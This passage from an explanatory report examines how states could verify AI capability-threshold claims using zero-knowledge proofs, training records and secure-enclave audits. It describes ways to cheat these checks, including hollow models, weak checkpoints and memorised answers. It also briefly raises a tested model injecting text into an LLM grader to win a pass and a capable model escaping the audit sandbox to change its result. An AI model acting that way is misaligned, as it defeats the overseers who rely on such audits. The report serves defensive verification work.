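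The random checks need a larger range than the model's data, because with only 2.1 billion possible challenges, a dishonest prover could keep trying until a false proof passed. Sable therefore keeps the data in the small range but draws its challenges from about 2<sup>124</sup> values. Solberg puts the error of the underlying protocol at 2<sup>−103</sup>, which includes the effect of a small computational puzzle that adds computation to each attempt.

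Lookups have a similar problem. In the lookup equation of the previous section, a forged pair *s* adds a term 1/(β + *s*) that nothing on the other side can match. But if the prover uses the same forged pair exactly *p* times, the terms add up to *p*/(β + *s*), which is zero modulo *p*. With a 255-bit prime, nobody could make that many lookups. Sable makes 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens, about fifty times its prime, so it splits them into 103 groups, each with fewer than *p* lookups.

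zkLLM's commitments rest on elliptic curves, which are slow to compute. Sable and FlashProve use hashes and a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundancy to data. To encode the numbers 3 and 5 modulo 7, for example, the prover treats them as the line 3 + 5*X* and records its values at *X* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 1, 6 and 4. Two different lines can agree at no more than one point, so changing either number changes at least three of the four values. The prover hashes the whole list, and the verifier asks to see a few random entries. With long lists, a prover who has tampered with the data is very unlikely to pass many such requests.

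Memory was already the main constraint in the 2024 demonstration, and larger models need far more. The record of one 16,384-token run through Qwen2.5-32B contains about 600 billion numbers, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. To avoid storing all of it, Sable's prover goes through the model one layer at a time, first forwards to commit to the values and then backwards to prove them, and recomputes what it has discarded. *NANOZK* also divides its proofs by layer. Solberg also sped up proving by generating the random challenges on the GPU and by recording the instructions for one layer and replaying them for the others. Replaying alone cut a 4,096-token proof from 133 to 106 seconds.

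In both systems, once the model has written its reply, the prover can run the whole text through the model in a single pass instead of proving each generated token separately. This pass gives the model's prediction at every position, which the prover can compare with the token that followed.

### What each proof covers

A Sable proof shows that the integer version of a model with the committed weights produced exactly the tokens in a whole reply from a given prompt. It also covers the stopping rule, because otherwise a prover could cut a reply short and the shortened reply would still verify. If the model chooses its tokens at random, the proof covers that too. The random seed comes from a hash of the prompt, the weight commitment, the sampling settings and a number chosen by the verifier, so neither side controls it alone. A prover could still decline to answer until it received a seed it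 liked. Solberg suggests counting refusals, or having the verifier send its number only after the prover has committed to answering. This would also stop a state from running the test ten times and submitting the best result.

Sable is not zero-knowledge, and its proofs gradually reveal the weights. In the small example above, any two of the four recorded values determine the line and therefore both numbers. Sable's lists are much longer, but half of the entries are enough to recover the rest. Each proof opens every list of weights at 153 random places out of 2<sup>22</sup>. After *T* proofs, a verifier who keeps them all holds an expected fraction of 1 − *e*<sup>−153*T*/2²²</sup> of each list, which reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. A single evaluation in the invented case would exceed this if each of the 100 tasks takes a million tokens, since covering them in pieces of 4,096 tokens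 would take more than 24,000 proofs. Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve does hide the weights, and its proofs are smaller, at about 19 MB compared with 135 MiB for Sable's 4,096-token proof. A single processor thread takes about 21 seconds to check one. The owner first spends 39 minutes committing to the weights. That commitment covers roughly 16 million requests before the owner has to renew it, and the invented case would use less than one per cent of them.

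FlashProve covers less in other respects. It handles texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the token the model rates most probable after the given text. It does not check random sampling or detect when a reply has been truncated. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply but applies a looser criterion than "most probable". Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this mode was no slower in Anthropic's tests. FlashProve reveals the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time needed to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, as Infobae reports.

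The restriction to the most probable token matters less for a threshold test than for a commercial service. If the model makes no random choices and the harness and practice systems are fixed, the evaluation has only one possible result, so the prover gains nothing by repeating it.

A distrustful state would also want to know that the proof system is correct. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. Help Net Security notes that this proof does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree. People still have to compare them by hand. But each state could write its own verifier from the published specification.

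Neither system yet proves the threshold statement from the previous section, which hides the tasks and the exact score, because both require the verifier to have the prompt and the reply. The remedy, as in the 2024 demonstration, is a further proof about the individual proofs. Solberg estimates that the first stage of such a proof would add about a tenth to Sable's proving time, but has so far built only the part that handles hashes.

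### How far the integer version departs from the original

Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, where the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. The same model can therefore give slightly different answers on different GPUs, or even on the same GPU under different workloads. Sable and FlashProve avoid this by proving an integer version of the model, which gives the same result everywhere.

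Solberg compared three integer models with their 16-bit originals. The last three columns show how often both versions gave the highest probability to the same next token, and how many percentage points lower the integer version scored on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Model | Increase in perplexity | Same next token | Loss on MMLU | Loss on GSM8K |
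|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Ordinary 8-bit compression does less damage, lowering Qwen2.5-32B's scores by at most 0.2 points on MMLU and 0.4 on GSM8K. For FlashProve, Anthropic reported that the integer version's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another, but ran no task benchmarks.

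Small differences add up over a long reply. Of 192 replies that Anthropic had generated with ordinary arithmetic, none matched the integer model's first choice at every position, according to Ticong. A prover therefore has to run the evaluation on the integer version from the start, because it cannot exactly prove a transcript generated in the usual way. This is practical, since Solberg's software generates text with the integer Qwen2.5-32B about as fast as a standard 8-bit version when serving one user, and at 79 per cent of the 8-bit version's speed when serving 32.

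The difference between the integer version and the original weakens a non-crossing claim more than a crossing claim. If the integer version solves 62 tasks, a crossing claim about that version is true whatever the original would have scored. But an integer version that solves 48 tasks may belong to an original that solves 52. The losses above come from short questions, and nobody has measured them for tasks that run to a million tokens. Average scores can also hide changes in behaviour. On GSM8K, the integer Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a long step-by-step style, which the original used for only 92. If the harness limits tokens, such a change could move the score by more than the rounding errors do.

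### The price of the invented run

In the previous section's invented case, the proof would take almost nine years for a model with 250,000 parameters and only 1,000 tokens per task. In a realistic version, the model might have 100 billion active parameters, and each of the 100 tasks might take a million tokens, including the commands the model sends and the replies it reads. One task then amounts to 10<sup>17</sup> parameter-tokens, and the whole evaluation to 10<sup>19</sup>.

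At FlashProve's rate, the proof would take 5.6 million seconds on one GPU, or about 65 days. At zkLLM's rate, it would take about 9.6 years. The prover can divide the work, so a thousand GPUs at FlashProve's rate would need about an hour and a half. At Sable's rates for Qwen2.5-32B and the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg quotes, the proof would cost between $3,300 and $5,200. Proving a crossing claim could take only about 32 GPU-days, because the prover needs to prove only 50 of the tasks that the model solved.

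These figures are extrapolations. No one has proved a run of this size, and the result depends heavily on which measurement one extends:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 ps | 56–87 days |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 ps | 65 days |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.36–6.27 ps | 1.1–2 years |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, extended to texts of 100,000 tokens | about 2.6 ps | 10 months |
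| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, extended to texts of a million tokens | about 22 ps | 7 years |
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | 30.2 ps | 9.6 years |

The two long-text rows account for attention, which makes proving time per token rise with the length of the text because each token draws on all earlier ones. Sable took 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for one text of 16,384, the same total number of tokens. If the extra time grows in proportion to length, a text of 100,000 tokens takes about five times as long per token as one of 4,096, and a text of a million tokens almost fifty times as long. These estimates are rough because a wider model uses a smaller share of its computation for attention, and some models restrict most of their attention to nearby tokens.

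Memory is a more immediate limit. Solberg's prover ran out of memory on a single 32,000-token text, even with a 96 GB GPU. FlashProve's limit is lower still, at 1,024 tokens. Cutting a long transcript into windows of that size would prove only what a model does with access to the last thousand tokens, and a model in the middle of a break-in needs the record of its earlier attempts. The prover would have to carry the model's record of earlier tokens from one proof to the next and show that it had not altered that record.

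The estimate of 65 days also assumes that one pass checks every token the model wrote. If each token needed its own window, the time would rise about a thousandfold at FlashProve's default setting. The estimate also assumes efficient batching. Proving 24 windows together takes 223 seconds, or about nine seconds each, but proving one alone takes 58.8 seconds, according to the FlashProve figure quoted in *Maverick* (2026).

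The verifier has much less work to do than the prover. At FlashProve's proof size for Llama 4 Maverick, 100 million tokens would require about 98,000 proofs, totalling 1.8 terabytes. One processor core could check them in 24 days, and a 24-core machine could do it in one day.

Computing time is no longer a good reason to call zero-knowledge proofs impractical for the model's own arithmetic on texts of a few thousand tokens. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proving a computation once took many orders of magnitude more computing than running it. Anthropic now measures proving at 70 to 95 times the GPU time that a standard system needs to process the same text. A commercial service could hardly afford that for every answer, but two states that need a single evaluation before a costly halt could. Zero-knowledge proofs remain impractical for long agent tasks, for which memory and attention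 are unsolved problems, and for the parts of an evaluation that take place outside the model.

### Tools and graders

A proof of inference treats everything in the prompt as given. In the invented case, that includes the replies from the practice systems, which may well make up most of the million tokens. Those tokens add to the prover's work, but the proof confirms only that the model gave the stated responses to them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explicitly leaves the truth of tool outputs out of scope.

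Having the testing state run the practice systems and vouch for their replies, as suggested in the previous section, would add very little proving time. If that state publishes a hash of each transcript, the prover has to compute the same hash inside the proof. Sable's hash component takes less than three microseconds for 64 bytes, so a million tokens of about four bytes each would take less than a fifth of a second, compared with more than 15 hours to prove the model's work on the same task. Signatures would add some work, but each transcript needs only one.

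Neither Sable nor FlashProve attempts the alternative of proving the operation of the simulated computers themselves. As a compromise, an enclave trusted by both sides could run the practice systems and sign their replies, while a zero-knowledge proof covered the model. The verifier would then have to trust the enclave for the environment but not for the model's computation.

Solberg's verifier requires the full token sequence, including any instructions placed before the user's prompt, because a hidden prefix would change what the proof establishes. In an evaluation, such a prefix could contain the solution to the task, so the proof would also have to cover the harness, the agreed program that assembles each prompt.

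Many agent evaluations are harder to grade than the invented case, and some use a second language model to grade the transcript. If that model is as large as the one under test and reads the whole transcript, it doubles the computation needed for the proof. Using a model as the grader also creates a new opportunity for fraud, because the tested model's output might contain text that causes the grader to award a pass, and the proof would confirm only that the grader awarded it.

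### Proving only a sample

Anchuri and colleagues replace full cryptographic proofs with a protocol that checks a random sample of the computation. This takes less computation than proving every step, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If a fraction *f* of the steps is false, *k* independent samples miss all of them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the method easily catches widespread cheating but rarely catches isolated changes.

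Song applies sampling to models running in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so no integer version is needed. The provider commits to its weights and settings, serves the reply, and records intermediate results. It then proves randomly chosen blocks of the computation, each of which must match a reference calculation to within the expected rounding error. In tests on five models, Song found no false alarms among about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication. The paper is by one independent researcher and has not been peer-reviewed. Its full hidden-weight proof, for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

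FlashProve-Next is meant to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model. At its default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply, and the verifier is not guaranteed to detect it. Song argues that this matters little commercially, because a provider that substitutes a cheaper model usually does so for the whole reply. But a state that wants a particular score isn't trying to save computation, so it could run the real model throughout and change only the twenty or so tokens that contain the secret string. Song says the system does not protect against such small changes.

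Stricter settings do not make sampling practical when very few tokens are false. To catch a reply in which half of the tokens are false, Song draws 105 samples, which all miss the false tokens with probability 2<sup>−105</sup>. That leaves a safe margin even if the provider tries 2<sup>64</sup> times. For the same miss probability, catching a reply in which a tenth of the tokens are false takes 691 samples. Catching twenty false tokens in a million would take about 3.6 million samples, more than the text has tokens, so the prover might as well prove everything.

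*Maverick* instead moves the work to the verifier, so the model's owner only has to run the model. Its client evaluates part of the model itself, so a state trying to keep the weights from the country doing the checking could hardly accept the arrangement.

Sampling works better for a threshold claim if the states sample whole tasks instead of tokens. Suppose the prover commits to 62 transcripts of solved tasks, and the verifier picks 20 at random for full proof. If the model had really solved fewer than 50 tasks, at least 13 of the transcripts would be false, and the chance that the sample included none of them is about 0.3 per cent. At FlashProve's rate, the 20 proofs would take about 13 GPU-days instead of 65. But the method needs a comfortable margin above the threshold. A prover that had solved 49 tasks but claimed 50 would have to forge only one transcript, and a sample of 20 would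 miss it 60 per cent of the time.

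## The Hollow-LLM attack: which model has been proved

Even a proof that covers all 100 tasks applies only to the committed weights, and the verifier cannot see where those weights came from. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026) shows how far the committed model can differ from the one the verifier expects.

The verifier accepts any weights that open the commitment and produce the output when run in the declared architecture (the number of layers, their widths and how they connect). Acceptance does not depend on how the prover obtained the weights, what other models it owns, or how much computing it did when it first produced the output.

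### A small model in a large architecture

Gong and colleagues consider a company that sells access to a model with a public architecture and secret weights. The company answers customers immediately and proves selected answers later. A dishonest company declares a large model but chooses weights that make it behave exactly like a smaller one. It then answers customers with the small model and uses the large one only for proofs. Every proof is valid because the declared architecture with the committed weights does produce those answers.

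The paper addresses systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT, and its experiments run zkGPT's proof procedure on a 20-core desktop processor. The small model has 6 layers and a width of 512, and the largest declared model has 12 layers and a width of 1,024. The times below are multiples of the honest small model's time.

| Model that answers | Declared model | Writing a reply | Proving | Verifying | Proof size |
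|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45.6 KB |
| Small | Twice the layers | 1 | 1.69 | 1.72 | 83.5 KB |
| Small | Twice the width | 1 | 1.87 | 1.30 | 48.2 KB |
| Small | Twice the layers and width | 1 | 4.81 | 2.48 | 88.3 KB |
| Large | Large | 3.1 | 4.74 | 2.56 | 88.3 KB |

In the last two rows, the proofs are the same size and take almost the same time to generate and check, but the dishonest company writes its replies in a third of the time. These are tiny models with 64-token prompts, but the attack relies on algebra and should work on models of any size. It should also work against FlashProve, which also reveals the architecture and hides the weights. Nobody has reported testing this. The attack does not apply to models with public weights, the only ones for which Solberg recommends Sable.

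The attack contradicts a common description of these proofs without breaking any cryptography. Gong and colleagues report that Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, tells readers that such a certificate contains "details such as model size and parameters".

The conference's reviewers found the motive weak. Customers care about answer quality, so they might notice a large exaggeration, and a small one would save little money. Between states, the motive depends on how the agreement defines its threshold. If the threshold is a score, a hollow model's score is still real, because a model that solves 62 tasks has solved them whatever its real size. If the threshold is a number of parameters, a state that wants to appear further ahead than it is could declare far more parameters than its model effectively uses.

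The attack could also help a state that wants to appear weaker. Suppose a rival has learned from spies that the state's best model has 100 layers. The state could present a different 100-layer model whose weights behave like those of a much smaller one, and the rival might accept a proof about it as a proof about the best model. The state may not need the attack, because it could instead use a copy of its best model saved early in training, which has the same architecture but is weaker.

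Gong and colleagues offer no complete defence. The prover could add proofs about the weights, for instance that no matrix is all zeros, but this takes a lot of computation and an attacker could probably find other weights that pass. Auditors could send difficult prompts without warning, or switch off parts of the model and see whether its answers change. Either test would make cheating riskier but would not rule it out. Running the model in a secure enclave would give stronger evidence of what the prover computes, but the verifier would have to trust the hardware.

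### Memorised answers and weaker models

Substituting a different model is a more serious problem for a threshold attestation than exaggerating a model's size. *NANOZK* notes that only contracts currently deter AI companies from secretly serving a cheaper model, and a state can hardly rely on a contract with a rival.

The weights behind a crossing claim might contain the answers. At 32 bytes each, the 100 secret strings would take up 3.2 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of what a model with 100 billion parameters can store. A state that had stolen the tasks could train its model to recognise each practice system and print the matching string. A proof of the resulting score would be valid even though the model had not broken into anything.

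A state making a non-crossing claim can submit a weaker model, such as an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), a smaller model, or a version trained to forget how to attack computers. It can still follow every step of the protocol honestly. The commitment prevents it from changing the weights later, but not from choosing weak ones at the start.

### The order of commitments

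Committing to the model before the auditor draws the items, as Luck and colleagues propose, can largely prevent memorised answers. The protocol of Liang and colleagues also fixes in advance what the auditor will measure and the range of acceptable results. In the invented case, the order would be:

1. The states agree on the harness, the grader, the passing score and the number of runs.
2. The model's owner publishes one commitment to its weights.
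3. The testing state writes the tasks and commits to them.
4. Both states contribute to the random seed for the model's sampling.
5. The testing state releases the tasks, and the owner runs the model and proves the score.

The owner should make only one commitment per claim. Otherwise it could commit to ten slightly different models and prove only the best result, which would help it about as much as running the same model ten times and picking the best run.

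It also matters that the testing state writes the tasks after the owner commits, instead of drawing them from an older collection. Suppose the collection holds 1,000 tasks, and the owner's spies stole 300 of them before the owner committed to its weights. A random draw of 100 would include about 30 stolen tasks. A model that can solve only 30 per cent of unfamiliar tasks would solve those 30 and about 21 of the other 70, or about 51 in total, just above the threshold.

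If writing 100 new tasks takes too long, the testing state can at least generate new secret strings. The model could not have memorised these strings, but it might still have memorised how to break into each system. New systems with new weaknesses therefore provide better evidence, but they are more expensive to build and harder to compare in difficulty with earlier tests.

None of this helps much with a claim that a model has not crossed the threshold. An owner who wants a low score doesn't need to see the tasks in advance, and can commit to a weak model before anyone has written them.

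### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A verifier can rule out some weaker substitutes by checking that the tested model is the one the state uses. The two methods described earlier, random challenges to a public service and hashes that the chips take at testing and deployment, compare the model in use with the commitment. They rule out a weaker substitute only if they cover the state's strongest model.

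Comparing hashes is also difficult because a zero-knowledge proof normally covers an integer version of the model, whose weights have a different hash from the original's. The state would have to either deploy the integer version or prove that it obtained the integer weights by rounding the deployed ones according to an agreed rule. Rounding is a simple calculation compared with running the model, so the extra proof should be feasible.

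Developers also keep changing their models after testing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that one version of a model resulted from an earlier one through a declared series of updates on committed data, for cases where the developer has adjusted only a small part of the model's parameters. The proof fails if the developer skips an update, changes the training settings or uses data that the agreed policy forbids. A verifier could then trace a model from the tested version to the current one, but could not assume the old score still applies, because even a little extra training can change what a model can do.

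### Proofs of training

A proof of training shows how the developer produced the weights. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models built from decision trees, defines it as a proof that the prover knows a dataset *D* matching one commitment and a model *M* matching another, such that *M* = Train(*D*), where Train is the training procedure. The verifier learns nothing else about *D* or *M*.

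This would be the strongest link between a commitment and a real model. An earlier system, ZKAudit, also shows how to connect the committed model to a test. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, the developer first proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights, and auditors can later request a proof of any function of the data and weights. In a threshold attestation, that function would be the evaluation.

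Training is much harder to prove than a single run of the model. Each step includes a forward pass, a backward pass that calculates how to change every weight, and an update, and a large model may need hundreds of thousands of steps. Liang and colleagues compare their own system, zkLLMPoT, with earlier ones:

| System | Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Commitment | Proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
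| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | A training run | 3,690 s | 600 s |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | One training step | Included in proving | 328 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | One training step | 218 s | 882 s |
| zkLLMPoT | OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | One evaluation of a finished model | 175 s | 58.8 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | One evaluation of a finished model | 206 s | 42.4 s |

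Proving 100,000 steps one after another at Kaizen's rate would take 2.8 years, and that rate is for an image-recognition model about ten thousand times smaller than the one in the invented case.

zkLLMPoT is so much faster because, despite its name ("PoT" stands for "proof of training"), it does not prove training. It proves how well a finished model predicts texts that the auditor chooses, so the length of the training run makes no difference. It can also prove that the model does better than an earlier committed version, which is evidence that the developer improved the model but not of how. The proving times are still sums of separately timed operations, as noted earlier.

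The owner has to commit to each set of weights only once. This takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on one graphics processor, or about three and a half to four hours for 100 billion parameters if the rate holds. Proving time grows more slowly with model size. The largest model in the study has 104 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its estimated proving time is only 8.3 times as long, at 130.6 seconds compared with 15.7.

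### A design for recording a large training run

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that developers could prove large training runs if they recorded them suitably and verifiers checked random parts. Their proposal covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Nobody has built the whole system they propose.

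Before training, the developer writes a specification of the model and every operation in a training step. It then publishes

*h* = *H*(*H*(specification) ‖ *R*(data) ‖ *R*(*W*<sub>0</sub>)),

where *W*<sub>0</sub> is the initial weights and *R* is a Merkle root, a single hash that commits to a long list. To calculate the root, the developer hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. It can later prove any one of a billion entries by showing about 30 hashes. The specification itself stays secret.

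During training, the developer's machines publish Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer at every step, and link the steps in a hash chain. Devices on the network connections between servers separately record hashes of the traffic, which makes it harder to fabricate a record of a run that never happened. The verifier commits to a random seed before training starts and reveals it only when the record is final. The verifier uses the seed to choose which steps and values to check, so the developer cannot know in advance which ones it must report honestly.

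The proofs cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed. This rules out Freivalds' check, because *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* add numbers in different orders and round differently, so even a correctly computed result could fail. Instead, the proof recalculates randomly chosen entries of each matrix product in the same order as the GPU. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, 4,605 random checks have about a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of missing all of them. Checking every entry would take about 82,000 times as much work.

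The design has three types of proof:

- A genesis proof covers the first training step. The verifier picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer trains on them and proves the result. This connects the secret specification to a computation that really took place.
- Step proofs do the same for later steps that the verifier selects. Each also shows that the new weights follow from the previous ones.
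- An ex-ante attestation enforces a limit that the developer accepts before training. For a limit on computing, each step proof adds the step's operations to a running total, *F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + *F*<sub>step</sub>(*t*), and shows that *F*(*t*) is still within the limit.

The most immediate use is for the computing limit, because the European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations and relies on developers to report their own totals. A benchmark score is unknown before training, so the developer would prove it afterwards from the final weights. The evaluation proof and the training record would then refer to the same commitment.

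### Estimated cost and open problems

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose verification chips. They expect the training overhead to be a single-digit percentage, and their detailed estimate for a $100 million run of a 405-billion-parameter model is 2 to 10 per cent. Other researchers had earlier estimated that the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training would be about 500,000 times the cost of the training.

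Most of the new estimate comes from making GPUs give exactly the same result every time, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in the team's tests. Those tests used a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, whereas the original 405-billion-parameter run used more than 16,000. The estimate also excludes tensor parallelism, a common way to divide each layer among several GPUs. With current software, making that step repeatable could add another 6 to 10 per cent, although the team hopes to avoid most of this with new code.

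Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. A programme of 10 such proofs and about 10,600 smaller ones would cost $326,000, or a third of a per cent of the training budget. These figures assume proving speeds that the team has not yet measured.

The estimate of 36 months depends on solving three of the 13 open problems the paper lists. Developers need a fast way to make the backward pass of attention repeatable, a standard way to match network traffic with the values in the model, and a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic. The proof is the riskiest of the three. Nobody has produced one for a language model with even a million parameters, and the team says a fundamental obstacle to producing one would force it to redesign the protocol.

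The basic design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, training spread over several data centres, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities of leading models increasingly depend on mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning. A record of pre-training alone would omit the later training that might cause a model to cross the threshold.

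### What a training record would add to a threshold claim

For a crossing claim, a training record would be further evidence against memorised answers, because a dataset committed before the tasks existed cannot contain their answers. For a non-crossing claim, the record would show whether the tested weights came from the end of the run or from an early checkpoint. The verifier could also choose which checkpoint to test, if the developer had kept it or could recreate it. Storage limits this choice because one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, and the design keeps only about the last 100 steps, or 81 terabytes.

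Like sampled proofs of inference, this method is weak at catching isolated changes. If 1 per cent of all steps are false, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.004 per cent chance of missing them all. If just one step in 100,000 is false, the same sample has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A developer might need only one false step to replace the weights with another model's and continue the record from there. Proving every step would prevent this, but Peigné and colleagues do not consider that version ready for use.

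The design also does not yet show where the initial weights came from. A state could train a strong model in secret, declare its weights as the starting point, and record a short additional run that stays well within the agreed limit. The team plans to fix this with a proof that the initial weights came from an agreed random procedure.

Even with that remedy, the record covers only the runs a state declares. To support a claim that no model the state possesses has crossed the threshold, the verifier would also need a reliable account of the state's AI chips and what they have computed.

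## Attestable Audits: a benchmark run inside a secure enclave

FlashProve and Sable require the state that runs the model to read the test, and their proofs do not cover the replies of the computers that the model attacks. A secure enclave can remove both problems if a state with physical access to the chip cannot extract its secrets. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Cambridge prototype that runs a secret test on a secret model and publishes only a signed result. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, had already built a platform for testing secret models on secret test sets inside a GPU enclave. The Cambridge team added a public record of each result and a way to link it to the model people later use.

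### The protocol, message by message

In the invented case, one state wants to show that its model solves at least 50 of the testing state's 100 tasks. Both states first read the source code of the enclave's software, build it themselves and note the hash of the finished image. The audit then takes seven steps:

1. The enclave starts from that image and generates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs a report containing the public key and a measurement, which is a set of hashes of the firmware and the image. The private key never leaves the enclave.
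2. Each state compares the measurement with the hash it noted and checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If both match, the public key belongs to an enclave running the software they inspected.
3. The model's owner uses the public key to create a random encryption key and a sealed copy of it that only the enclave can open. It encrypts the weights with the random key and sends the enclave both the encrypted weights and the sealed copy.
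4. The testing state does the same with its audit code and tasks, using a different random key. Neither state can read what the other has sent.
5. The enclave decrypts both uploads and runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops malicious code in either upload from changing the enclave's own software.
6. The audit code returns one aggregate result. The hardware signs a second report, which connects the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the tasks.
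7. The enclave publishes the result and the report in a public log and shuts down. It has no permanent storage, so nothing carries over to the next run.

In the sixth step of the paper's pseudocode, the hardware signs the hashes of the model and the audit but not the result, which the enclave publishes separately. This is a gap, because anyone could then present a genuine report with a different score. According to the paper's text, the signed report does include the result. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out details that a real system would need, such as protection against replayed messages.

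The hardware measures only the image the enclave started from. The weights and tasks arrive later, and the software in the image hashes them. A state therefore has to trust the chip for the measurement and rely on its own reading of the source code for everything else in the report.

In the Cambridge design, the audit code is kept secret from the developer, as the tasks are, because the auditor agrees on it with a regulator instead. Rival states have no common regulator, so they would do better to put the harness, the grader and the threshold in the image that both have inspected, and encrypt only the tasks. Otherwise the testing state's code could return "yes" for any reason.

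The practice systems can also run inside the enclave, though the prototype did not include this. The signed report then covers their replies, which a zero-knowledge proof of the model leaves out, and the testing state never sees how the model attacks them. However, a model good enough at breaking into computers to cross the threshold might also break out of the sandbox and change the result before the hardware signs it. The states could reduce this risk by running the practice systems in a second enclave and keeping the grader where the model cannot connect to it.

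### From the tested model to the deployed one

If a model is too large for the audit enclave, the owner can first load it into one large enough to hold it. That enclave stores each weight with fewer bits, returns the smaller model in encrypted form, and publishes a signed report linking the hashes of the two versions. This one extra signature replaces the separate proof that zero-knowledge methods need to show that the tested weights are a rounded copy of the deployed ones. As with an integer version, the score applies only to the smaller model.

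After the audit, a user can check that an answer comes from the audited model. A new enclave downloads the earlier reports from the log and includes them in its own first report. When the provider loads its model, the enclave computes the model's hash and shuts down if it differs from the one in the log. The user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement linking the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user could later show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

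Under a threshold agreement, an inspector could take the user's place. The check would work only if the state ran its model in enclaves and let the inspector send prompts.

### What a single yes reveals

The enclave can reduce the result to one word. In the hypothetical example, an observer who sees "yes" learns only that the score is between 50 and 100.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives a general limit for this kind of leakage. The answers to *K* questions, each with |*A*| possible answers, reveal at most *K* · log<sub>2</sub>|*A*| bits. A single yes-or-no answer therefore reveals at most one bit. If the run can also end in an error, there are three possible answers and the limit rises to about 1.6 bits.

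A single bit can still reveal something valuable, for example if all 100 secret tasks are variations on the camouflage pattern mentioned earlier. The model's owner therefore needs a way to check tasks it cannot read. Rajore and colleagues also propose opening a random sample of committed items for inspection, and point out that an enclave can confirm that the test uses the committed items without a zero-knowledge proof. The enclave can also run an agreed check on the whole test set and publish only whether the set passed. For the invented suite, the testing state could supply a working attack on each practice system, and the enclave could confirm that every attack retrieves the secret string. This would rule out unsolvable tasks, but not absurdly difficult ones.

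The audit can leak information beyond its answer. Encryption hides a file's content but not its length, so a 200-gigabyte upload suggests a model with about 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The length of the run suggests how much text the model wrote. Rowstron mentions holding every answer back for a constant time, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement it. Two states could pad the upload to an agreed size and release the answer at an agreed time. The protocol also publishes plain hashes, so outsiders can see when an owner submits the same model again. Replacing each hash with a commitment that uses a fresh random number would hide this from the public, but the check on deployed models would then have to use the commitment.

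### Asking again

Repeated questions at different thresholds reveal the exact score. Suppose the testing state asks about 75 after the first "yes" and gets a "no", which places the score between 50 and 74. It then asks about 62 (yes), 68 (no), 65 (no) and 63 (no). After six answers, including the first, it knows that the model solved exactly 62 tasks. Seven questions are enough to find any score from 0 to 100.

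Questions about parts of the test reveal more than the total score does. If each of 100 runs covers one task, the testing state learns which tasks the model can solve, which the single-bit answer was supposed to keep secret. Rowstron's remedy is a limit on questions, enforced by the enclave. With 40 questions and four possible answers to each (true, false, unsure and error), a session reveals at most 80 bits, too little to copy a model's weights or a 256-bit key but far more than the seven bits needed to give the total score. The limit applies to a single session, so the states would also have to limit the total over all sessions.

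The Cambridge protocol already makes it hard for either state to repeat a run alone. Each enclave has a new key, so both states must encrypt and send their data again for every run, and either can refuse. Since an enclave keeps no record of earlier runs, the states need the public log to count them. They should also log the start of each run, because the party hosting the enclave could otherwise cut the enclave's connection after an unwelcome result and call the run a technical failure.

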